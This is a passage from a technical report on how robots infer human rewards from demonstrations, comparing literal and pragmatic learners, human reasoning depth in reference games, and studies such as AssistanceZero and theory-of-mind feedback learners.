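Milli and Dragan prove the point with a numerical example, which fits the pavement story if the person can also take a wide detour round the lawn. Nine people each demonstrate a route. For three of them the grass is fine to walk on, and two of these walk on it while one takes the pavement. For the other six the grass is harmful, and two of these take the pavement while four make the detour.

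| Route | Grass fine, both models | Grass harmful, model 1 | Grass harmful, model 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grass | 2/3 | 0 | 0 |
| Pavement | 1/3 | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| Detour | 0 | 2/3 | 1/3 |

Model 1 matches the observed frequencies exactly, and makes the nine routes four times as probable as model 2 does. But after a walk on the pavement it gives each reward 1/2, while model 2 gives "harmful" 2/3. The probability of naming all nine rewards correctly is 0.125 for model 1 and 0.148 for model 2. (The published proof has one factor of 2/3 too many in the second figure, which would reverse the conclusion.)

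The example depends on a mistaken prior. Both models start from equal probabilities, although harmful grass is twice as common as fine grass in the data, and model 2's error happens to compensate for this. With a prior of 2/3 on "harmful", model 1 scores 0.148 and model 2 only 0.128.

The problem can also arise with a correct prior. Suppose nine people in ten keep to the left of whichever route they take. One model includes this habit and the correct overall probability of taking the pavement, 75%, but treats the choice of route as independent of the reward. A second model, L0, uses T0's probabilities for the route but doesn't account for which side people keep to. The first model predicts walks better, by an average of 0.15 nats per walk, but learns nothing about the grass however many walks it observes.

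A builder who picks a model of the teacher by how well it predicts held-out demonstrations could therefore pick the wrong one. It is safer to collect demonstrations from people whose reward the builder knows, and score the rewards that the robot infers from them. Milli and Dragan suggest fitting the model to that score directly, but point out that this is harder because the calculation for each demonstration includes a sum over all possible rewards.

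### Speakers and listeners at different levels

Naszádi and colleagues tested mismatches in reasoning depth in a simulated language game. A speaker names the colour of one picture, its shape, or both, and the listener has to pick that picture from a set of five. The speakers are T1 and T2, and the listeners are L0 and L1. The listener first learns the words from examples, so its vocabulary has errors.

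In the first column of results, the listener learned as L0 from T1 and changed level only for the test. In the second column, the listener learned from the speaker shown and kept the same level throughout. The test speaker there was always T1.

| Listener | Speaker | Accuracy, level changed for the test | Accuracy, level fixed since learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| L0 | T1 | 85.5% | 80.7% |
| L0 | T2 | 80.5% | 79.1% |
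| L1 | T1 | 85.6% | 84.8% |
| L1 | T2 | 81.2% | 83.2% |

At test time, the speaker's depth affected accuracy far more than the listener's. Moving from T1 to T2 lowered accuracy by four or five points, while giving the listener another level added 0.7 points with T2 and almost nothing with T1. T2 relies on the listener to infer what it leaves out, so it uses 1.09 words on average compared with T1's 1.24, but a listener who hasn't learned the vocabulary well needs the extra words.

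The ranking, applied one level up, implies that L1 should do at least as well with T2 as with T1. Instead, L1 scores 81.2% with T2 and 85.6% with T1, because two assumptions fail. T2 maximises accuracy minus a penalty for words, not accuracy alone, and it wrongly models its listener as knowing the words perfectly, so its greater depth need not help.

Learners that reasoned about the speaker during learning scored about four points higher with either speaker. This result favours pragmatic learners, but both speakers chose their words for a listener, so the study had no T0 and did not test the pairing ranked last.

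Machines can also be the teachers. In *Must AI Spell It Out?*, Das, Demberg and Feit (2026) had 114 people monitor four simulated drones with the help of a voice assistant. One version named every problem in full ("drone 3, battery low"). The other shortened the alert to "battery low" when the person had reason to expect trouble with drone 3, and used the time saved to give more warnings. People understood the short alerts almost as reliably as the full ones, and they caught more problems overall with the second version.

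A listener can fill in "drone 3" from the briefing alone, without considering why the assistant left it out, so L0 with the right prior would manage it too. The study therefore supports machine speakers that track what people know, and gives less support to ones that rely on people to reason about the speaker. Das and colleagues cite an earlier finding that people read an ambiguous message less pragmatically when they believed it came from ChatGPT, even though they rated its abilities highly, so how deeply a person reasons may depend on who they think they are dealing with.

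### Robustness against control

In reply to Milli and Dragan, Lazarski and Fernández Fisac argue that a pragmatic robot responds more to what the person does and so leaves the person more control over the outcome, "regardless of modeling accuracy". Their block game is small enough to test both claims. The person and the robot each add a last block to complete a squat or a tall shape, and the robot starts by assigning a probability of 0.2 to squat.

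| Teacher and learner | Person wants squat (20% of cases) | Person wants tall (80% of cases) | Overall success |
|---|---|---|---|
| T1, L1 | Always succeeds | Always succeeds | 1.0 |
| T1, L0 | Always fails | Always succeeds | 0.8 |
| T0, L0 | Always fails | Always succeeds | 0.8 |
| T0, L1 | Always succeeds | Succeeds half the time | 0.6 |

The overall scores match the ranking exactly. Pairing a pragmatic robot (L1) with a literal person comes last, because the person sometimes starts a tall shape with a side block, which the robot interprets as a request for a squat one.

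The control claim also holds because, at this prior, L0 always builds the tall shape, while L1 builds the squat shape after a side block and the tall shape after a top block. This difference in the robot's responses is the same whatever the person actually does, so the claim doesn't require an accurate model of the human.

Milli and Dragan measure the average result for a person who behaves in a given way, while Lazarski and Fernández Fisac measure whether a person who knows how to ask for each goal can reach it. A literal person paired with L1 has this control over the outcome but doesn't use it.

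Which measure matters more depends on whether people can adapt. Someone who wants a tall shape and gets a squat one can succeed by trying the top block next time. But nothing a person tries will get a squat shape from L0 unless the robot's prior changes. Milli and Dragan suggest that simpler robots might be better overall if people find them easier to teach, but in the block game L0 is the simpler robot, and people can't teach it the squat shape.

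If people don't adapt, the choice between L0 and L1 depends on how many of them teach. When the robot's starting probability b for squat is below 1/3, L1 has the higher average success if the share of T1 users is above (1 − 3b)/(1 − b). This threshold is 98% at b = 0.01, 50% at b = 0.2, and 14% at b = 0.3. So when the robot starts with a strong prior against squat, L0 gives the least control, but L1 also needs the largest share of T1 users to do better on average.

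Average reward also doesn't distinguish between kinds of mistake. In the shortcut version of the pavement example, with a penalty of 0.4 for crossing harmful grass, L0 always crosses, and L1 crosses only after seeing the person on the grass. The four pairings earn 0.5, 0.3, 0.3 and 0.25, in the order of the ranking. With a literal person, L1 earns slightly less than L0 because it misses half of the safe shortcuts, but it never damages the grass, while L0 does so whenever crossing is harmful. Many people would accept a slightly lower average to avoid that damage.

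There is still little evidence for the control argument. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac's proofs cover only games solvable in one round with a perfectly rational person. In the block game, the fixed policy from earlier (always place at the side) gives the person the same control. In the shortcut example with a penalty of 2, L0 and L1 behave identically, so they give the person equal control.

### When the literal reading goes badly wrong

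In the grass-guessing example, L0 is too cautious when it learns from a teacher, but with a continuous reward it can be far too confident. Suppose the robot uses the maximum-entropy model from earlier, in which the weight w on walking on the grass can be any number, and the true w is 0 because walking on the grass is fine. To show the robot this, the person walks on the grass every time.

A literal learner sees someone pass up the pavement again and again, and concludes that the person prefers grass. As before, the best-fitting weight w is infinite, even after a single walk. A prior keeps the estimate finite, but it still grows with more walks. With a normal prior of mean 0 and standard deviation 1, the most probable w is 0.40 after one walk, 1.18 after five, 1.63 after ten and 3.36 after a hundred. After ten walks, the robot would give up as much as 1.6 points of reward to get onto the lawn.

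The robot would have learned better from T0, an ordinary walker who tosses a coin each time. After ten of T0's walks, the most probable w is between −0.6 and 0.6 in 89% of cases. The theorem does not rule out the worse result, because this lesson is not an improvement for this learner. The person teaches as if the robot were trying to determine whether the grass is fine or harmful, but the robot is estimating how much people like it. A more diligent teacher only makes that estimate worse. A pragmatic learner that expected such a lesson would conclude only that the grass does no harm.

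The gridworld studies couldn't have revealed this error. Milli and Dragan allowed only two values for each colour, 0 and −2, so their literal robot could never infer that someone liked orange tiles. Ho and colleagues used continuous weights when they found that standard IRL learns better from showing than from doing, but they allowed only the goal tile to have a positive weight. That limit makes the best estimate of the grass's weight exactly 0, the correct value, even after a hundred walks on it. Without the limit, the showing group's habit of looping over safe tiles could easily have looked like a preference for them.

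A builder who knows that nobody benefits from walking on grass can impose the same limit and keep the literal learner. If some users enjoy walking on it, the limit prevents the robot from learning their preference. To learn it, the robot would have to distinguish users who enjoy the grass from users who are teaching, even when both take exactly the same walks.

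## Estimating the teacher's depth and allowing for error

In the pavement example with α = 2, L1 is better than L0 only if more than 65% of demonstrators are T1. A builder therefore needs a rough estimate of how deeply people reason, and a learner that still works when that estimate is wrong.

### How deeply people reason

Most of the evidence comes from reference games, in which a listener must work out which object a speaker means. In *Learning to Reason Pragmatically with Cognitive Limitations*, Vogel, Gomez Emilsson and colleagues (2014) gave 180 people one such problem each. The objects were three faces: one with only a moustache, one with a moustache and glasses, and one with glasses and a hat. The speaker could say only one word.

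"Hat" fits one face, and 95% of people chose it. "Moustache" fits two, but the speaker could have said "glasses" for the one that also has glasses, so the face with only a moustache is likelier, and 77% chose it. "Glasses" also fits two, and the listener has to notice that a helpful speaker would have said "hat" for the face with the hat. Only 52% correctly chose the other face, about as many as if they had guessed between the two.

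L0 can solve "moustache" because T0 has only one word for the plainest face, but "glasses" requires L1. So people look like L0 at best on a first attempt.

In *Reasoning in Reference Games*, Franke and Degen (2016) used a similar game with 66 rounds per person, which let them estimate the share of people at each level. In *The Role of Reinforcement Learning in Pragmatic Reasoning Tasks*, Duff, Mayn and Demberg (2026) review a larger study of the same kind. Both studies count levels differently from this report, so the table describes what each listener expects.

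| What the listener expects | Closest level here | Franke and Degen, 51 listeners | Larger study, 254 listeners |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing beyond the literal meaning | Truth-table learner | 30% | 34% |
| A literal speaker | L0 | 56% | 26% |
| A helpful speaker | L1 | 14% | 40% |

But the robot is the listener, so its builder needs to know about speakers. Franke and Degen tested 50 speakers separately. They estimated that 12% chose any true message at random, as T0 does, 84% chose the message that would best inform a truth-table learner, and the remaining 4% thought about a listener like L0. In the pavement example, the last two groups would both walk on the grass whenever it is fine, so 88% of speakers are in effect T1, well above 65%.

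These speakers knew that their only task was to send a message. In the coloured-tile experiment, most people fitted the pedagogic model only when they were showing the task to someone. Someone building a robot would learn more from finding out whether users know the robot is watching than from any general estimate of human recursion depth.

Number-guessing games provide the other common estimate. Camerer, Ho and Chong suggest a mean of τ = 1.5 steps of reasoning, which implies that 22% of players take no steps, 33% take one, 25% take two and 19% take more. Madhyastha (2026) cites their work in *A Cognitively Grounded Bayesian Framework for Misinformation Susceptibility* for the claim that people rarely go beyond two steps, although 19% of players is not very rare.

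These shares don't transfer easily to teaching. If it takes one step to see that walking on fine grass is informative, 78% of people would see it. If it takes two, because they first have to imagine a learner who is imagining T0, only 44% would. The 78% figure favours L1, and the 44% figure favours L0.

A person's depth can also change during a task. Duff and colleagues argue that people start with the easiest way of interpreting messages and try harder ones when it fails. They built a simulation of this idea and tested it with people. Those who kept looking for solutions longer did better at the reference game, though some details did not fit the simulation. A low score may therefore mean that someone saw no reason to make the effort. *Sources of individual variability in a pragmatic reference game* (2026) examines both logical reasoning and theory of mind as sources of the differences between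 people.

People adjust to their partners too. Franke and Degen cite studies in which listeners quickly adapted to how much detail a particular speaker tended to give. In the earlier study, people read an ambiguous message less pragmatically when they thought ChatGPT had written it, which suggests that they would also adjust to a robot. A depth measured when two people interact may therefore be wrong when a person interacts with a machine.

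### Why depth and α are hard to separate

Zaslavsky and colleagues fitted two models to the answers that Vogel and colleagues collected. The rational speech acts model did best at depth 1 with α = 0.9, where its predictions had a correlation of 0.98 with people's choices. A close variant, in which the speaker also favours words that it uses often overall, did best at depth 5 with α = 1.2, where the correlation was 0.97. The data are a table of three words by three faces, which is far too little to choose between depth 1 and depth 5.

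Zaslavsky and colleagues reject the common view that α trades off against depth, because α determines what the recursion moves towards, while depth is only how far it has gone. This is mathematically correct, but a shallow teacher with a high α can still behave exactly like a deeper one with a low α.

In the pavement example, suppose people take the pavement one time in six when the grass is fine. All four explanations below fit that figure exactly. The last two columns show what each explanation predicts for the earlier example with two lawns, where T0 crosses the safe lawn 90% of the time.

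| Teacher | Takes pavement on fine grass | Takes it twice in two walks | Crosses the safe lawn |
|---|---|---|---|
| T1, α = 1.46 | 1/6 | 2.8% | 96% |
| T2, α = 1 | 1/6 | 2.8% | 90% |
| T3, α = 0.90 | 1/6 | 2.8% | 83% |
| One third T0, two thirds best-responding T1 | 1/6 | 8.3% | 97% |

Pavement demonstrations alone cannot separate the first three rows, however many there are, but adding a second task can if people keep the same α in both. Even then, telling 96% from 90% takes about 150 walks at the usual 5% error rate and 80% power, which is more than most users will tolerate.

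The mixed population in the last row is hard to detect from averages in either task. Detecting it requires observing the same people repeatedly, because the literal third keep taking the pavement and the others never do. Franke and Degen found the same problem. A model in which everyone reasons alike matched the average choices with a correlation of 0.997, but listeners' individual choices gave overwhelming evidence for a mixture of levels. For speakers, a population in which 95% had the same level did slightly better than an unrestricted mixture, but one with 99% did much worse.

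Accuracy doesn't even establish that people are reasoning recursively. Vogel and colleagues trained a small neural network on examples from a simulated speaker, retrained the speaker on the network's answers, and repeated this several times. The finished network maps features directly to an answer, with no model of a speaker. It still did worse on "glasses" than on the other words, scoring 70%. *High Performance on a Pragmatic Task* (2023) argues that people may also do well without the intended reasoning, and recommends asking them how they chose.

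This matters little for a robot that stays in one task, since the first three rows all give the same inference. It becomes a problem when the builder uses the fitted depth and α in a new task, where the rows give different predictions.

### A learner with a prior over levels

The robot can keep several levels in play and let each person's behaviour decide among them. It needs a prior P(k) over levels as well as one over rewards. After seeing n demonstrations from one person, its joint belief is

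P(r, k | d₁, …, dₙ) ∝ P(r) P(k) × Tk(d₁ | r) × … × Tk(dₙ | r)

Summing over k gives the belief about the reward, and the robot takes the action with the highest expected reward under that belief. Summing over r gives the belief about the person's level.

In the pavement example with α = 2, T0 takes the pavement on fine grass with probability 0.5 and T1 with probability 0.1. With equal weight on each, the average is 0.3. After one walk on the pavement, the robot therefore gives "fine" a probability of 0.3/1.3, or 0.23, which is between L0's 0.33 and L1's 0.09. The table shows each learner's average log loss in nats.

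| Learner | Person is T0 | Person is T1 |
|---|---|---|
| L0 | 0.48 | 0.26 |
| L1 | 0.65 | 0.17 |
| Equal weight on T0 and T1 | 0.50 | 0.20 |

Hedging costs 0.02 nats if the person is T0 and 0.04 if the person is T1, much less than choosing the wrong single level.

Hedging helps less once the robot has to act, because it can't take an action halfway between L0's and L1's. In the shortcut version with a penalty of 0.4, L0 crosses the grass after seeing the person on the pavement, while L1 and the hedging robot stay off it. Compared with always crossing, the hedging robot's choice loses 0.05 points on average if the person is T0 and gains 0.15 if the person is T1. It is better whenever the probability of T1 is above 25%, so here the builder needs only a rough estimate of how many people teach.

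The formula assumes that each person keeps one level throughout. A common shortcut is to average the levels first and treat every walk as a fresh draw from the average, but this makes the robot overconfident. After the same person takes the pavement five times, the shortcut gives "fine" a probability of 0.24%, while the joint update gives it 1.5%. The joint update's figure is higher because it accounts for the chance that the person is T0 on every walk, and T0 takes the pavement five times in a row about 3% of the time even when the grass is fine. If depth changes during a session, as Duff and colleagues suggest, the builder can add a small chance of switching levels between demonstrations.

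The robot learns about the person's level only when teachers at different levels behave differently. When the grass is harmful, both teachers always take the pavement, so even a thousand walks would leave the robot's belief about the level near 50%. When the grass is fine to walk on, three walks in a row across it raise the probability of T1 from 50% to 85%. To measure a user's level, a builder can therefore ask for a few demonstrations with a reward the builder already knows, as long as the user believes the robot doesn't know it.

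It also helps if the learner's prior includes a teacher who chooses at random, regardless of the reward. If the learner puts 5% of its prior on this teacher and splits the rest evenly between T0 and T1, then after seeing one walk on the grass it still assigns a 3.5% chance to the grass being harmful, whereas the other learners would be certain that it's fine. After five walks in a row, this falls to 0.5%. Without some allowance for error, a single mistake by the teacher can permanently rule out the true reward.

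### Why mixing did not help with real demonstrations

Milli and Dragan tried something similar on the coloured-tile paths, giving the pragmatic robot the step-by-step mixture of literal and pedagogic models described earlier. Although the mixture predicts people better, the robot inferred the rewards no more accurately than before.

One likely reason is that the mixture's advantage comes from a few odd steps. If those steps are about equally odd under every reward, they don't help identify the true reward.

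Milli and Dragan present their mixture as a way to estimate how pedagogic each person is, but the accuracy they plot is for one mixing probability shared by everybody. When they fitted individuals separately, the best values tended to fall into two groups, which a shared probability misses. The mixture also draws a new model at every step, so the robot can't conclude that a particular person isn't teaching. Their result therefore counts against mixing step by step, but it doesn't test the joint update over rewards and levels.

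The joint update is limited too, because the mixture's probability for any one demonstration always lies between those of its components. It helps only if real people's probabilities do too. Suppose people take the pavement 80% of the time on fine grass, because they like to keep their shoes clean. Neither T0 nor T1 allows for this, and no mixture of the two can. After one walk, the log loss is 0.64 for L0, 0.72 for the equal mixture and 1.01 for L1. Ignoring the walk would give 0.69, which is better than the mixture.

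A builder can handle such a habit only by identifying it and adding it to the model. Adding T2 and T3 would make matters worse here, because deeper teachers take the pavement on fine grass even less often than T1 does.

### A learner that models what the teacher thinks it knows

A robot can also rely less on guessing the teacher's depth by telling the teacher what it has concluded. Callaghan, Simmons and Admoni (2025), in *Second-order Theory of Mind for Human Teachers and Robot Learners*, proposed a learner that tracks what its teacher believes about it. The learner would infer whether the teacher was misreading its feedback or thought it too erratic to be worth listening to, then state its own confidence to correct the impression. The paper described the design but reported no results.

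*What Do You Think I Think?* (Callaghan, Simmons and Admoni, 2026) builds a version and tests it with people. The teacher sorts cards into two bins according to a secret rule. The cards vary in colour, fill, number and shape, with three possible values for each. Each rule uses one of these features and assigns one value to each bin, while cards with the third value can go in either, so there are 24 possible rules. After each card, the learner makes a statement, and the teacher ends the session when sure that the learner knows the rule.

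The learner holds several models of the teacher, which differ in how strong they assume two biases to be. The first bias leads teachers to keep showing typical examples of the rule and neglect the cards that would rule out alternatives. Someone teaching "red in bin 1, blue in bin 2" might keep placing red and blue cards without checking whether the learner has mistaken colour for shape. The second bias leads teachers to expect the learner to talk about the rule they have in mind, and to misread anything the learner says about something else. The learner gives more weight to the models that best predict the cards the teacher plays.

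The learner normally makes one statement about something it is unsure of. When it detects a large enough gap between what it knows and what the teacher seems to think it knows, it makes two, first saying what it thinks the teacher is trying to convey and then naming an alternative it hasn't ruled out. Planning over such nested beliefs would take a lot of computation, so Callaghan and colleagues use the nested model only to track beliefs, and they choose statements by simpler rules.

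Callaghan and colleagues recruited 35 people but excluded three who misunderstood the task and two who had software problems. The remaining 30 each taught three learners, in varying order. One comparison learner made two statements whenever the second-order model would have done so, but both were ordinary statements of confidence. The other made two statements at random times. The main measure was how much information each card gave the learner, relative to the best card available.

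| Measure | Result for the second-order learner |
|---|---|
| Informativeness of cards after one statement | Higher than with random timing (p < 0.001), no significant difference from the same timing |
| Informativeness of cards after two statements | Higher than with either comparison (p < 0.01 for each) |
| Cards needed to finish | Fewer than with the same timing (p < 0.05), but the overall test was not significant (p < 0.09) |
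| Usefulness of feedback | Rated 3.62, against 3.14 for each of the others |
| Teacher's confidence, time taken | No significant difference |

The timing and content of the feedback both seem to have helped. The teachers chose better cards without feeling more confident, and many said that the three learners were equally easy to teach or hard to tell apart. With only 24 rules, most people found a workable strategy whichever learner they had. The study is therefore better evidence that feedback can change how people teach than that the change saves them much effort.

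In the pavement example, after seeing a person take the pavement, such a robot could say that it now thinks the grass is harmful. A literal walker who happened to go that way would hear the mistake and could correct it. This works for both T0 and T1 because neither has to predict the robot's inference in advance, but the person must be listening and willing to reply.

### Fitting one model of people and stopping there

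A builder can avoid using levels by recording how people behave, fitting a model to the recordings, and computing the robot's best response to that model. The regress then stops after one step, and the builder doesn't have to specify whether the person in the model is teaching, partly teaching or not teaching at all.

Laidlaw and colleagues did this in a simplified version of the building game Minecraft, where a person sees the plan of a house and an assistant has to help build it without seeing the plan. A correct block earns a point and an incorrect one loses a point. There are more than 10^400 possible houses, too many for exact planning. Their assistant, AssistanceZero, uses a neural network to predict the finished house and the person's next action from everything that has happened so far, then searches ahead using those predictions.

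They compared eight models of the person. Two were trained by reinforcement learning to build the house well, and one of these approximates the exponential rule for T0. Three imitated recordings of five people building houses in 18 sessions, half of which included help from an experienced player. The other three combined imitation with search, so they plan ahead but favor moves a person would be likely to make. The table shows four of the eight models, and the imitation models in it use all the recordings. Lower prediction error is better.

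| Model of the person | Error in predicting people who build alone | House finished after 10 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning, near the exponential rule | 12.23 | 99% |
| Reinforcement learning with search | 6.85 | 100% |
| Imitation | 1.89 | 41% |
| Imitation with search | 1.98 | 75% |
| Real people | – | 80% |

The two models that only pursued reward predicted people badly, and assistants trained with them did worst when paired with the other models. Pure imitation predicted people best but built far too slowly because its small errors accumulated. As with the coloured tiles, the best predictor wasn't the best model to learn from. Laidlaw and colleagues chose imitation with search, which predicted slightly less well but produced assistants that worked better across the different models.

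In simulation, the resulting assistant built about 26% of the house and reduced the person's building actions from 245 to 179. An assistant trained to imitate the human helper built about 3% and saved only four actions.

Sixteen people then built the same house several times, alone and with each of three helpers, without being told which helper was which. For helpfulness, they rated AssistanceZero 3.1 out of 5, the imitation-trained assistant 1.7 and an expert human 4.0. They also needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero than when building alone. Participants were impressed by how AssistanceZero learned from corrections. If it had built the walls too high and the person broke one or two of the extra blocks, it removed the rest.

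When the person breaks one block, the assistant infers that they want the whole wall removed. L1 is meant to make this kind of inference, but nobody programmed the assistant to make it. The assistant learned from the simulated person that people who break one block of a row usually want the rest gone. A literal model of someone fixing their own house could produce the same pattern, so this doesn't show that the assistant models the person as teaching.

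The method's weakness is that people may behave differently once they have the assistant. The recordings show five people working alone or with a human helper, and a user who discovers that breaking one block is enough may start to break blocks purely as signals. The builder can record people with the new assistant, refit the model and train again, which restarts the recursion with real people supplying each new teacher policy. By the earlier argument for common-payoff games, no round lowers the payoff if people do at least as well with the current assistant as the people in the old recordings would have, and if each new assistant is a best response to how people now behave. In practice both the fitted model and the trained assistant are approximate, so the builder should measure the payoff after each round.

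Laidlaw and colleagues suggest training language-model assistants the same way, with another language model prompted to play the user. That would be much cheaper than recording people, but it would fit the assistant to the simulated user's depth of reasoning. The builder would have to check that depth against real users before relying on it.

### Signs that the assumed depth is wrong

The clearest sign is that the person keeps correcting the robot's confident conclusions. In the pavement example with α = 2, when L1 concludes that the grass is harmful, it will be wrong about one time in eleven if the person is T1, and one time in three if the person is T0.

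A builder can turn this into a test by counting how many of 20 such conclusions people correct. If half the lawns are fine and people correct every mistake, they will correct five or more conclusions 3% of the time with T1 and 85% of the time with T0. In practice, many people won't bother to correct mistakes, so a low count is weaker evidence than a high one.

A robot with a prior over levels can update it after each correction. Suppose it begins with equal weight on T0 and T1, sees the person take the pavement, and then learns that the grass was fine. T0 was five times as likely as T1 to take the pavement in that case, so the probability of T0 rises to 83%, and a second such correction raises it to 96%. A robot built as L1 corrects its belief about that lawn but makes the same mistake at the next one.

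Corrections can have other causes, such as a wrong prior or a missing option, so it helps to check which actions precede them. L0 and L1 both conclude that the grass is fine after seeing someone walk on it, so choosing the wrong one of them can't explain mistakes in that case. Those mistakes suggest that people sometimes step on harmful grass or have reasons the model leaves out. Mistakes that occur mainly after someone takes the pavement are consistent with the wrong depth, but they would also occur if harmful grass were rarer than the robot assumes. Comparing the robot's prior with the actual share of harmful lawns distinguishes these two explanations.

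When the robot assumes too little depth, the error is harder to notice because the robot is less sure than it should be. It asks questions the person thinks they have already answered, or waits for more demonstrations than it needs. The person may respond by repeating lessons. Callaghan and colleagues point out that people also repeat lessons when the robot has understood but hasn't made that clear, so the builder should check what the robot believed at the time before adding a level.
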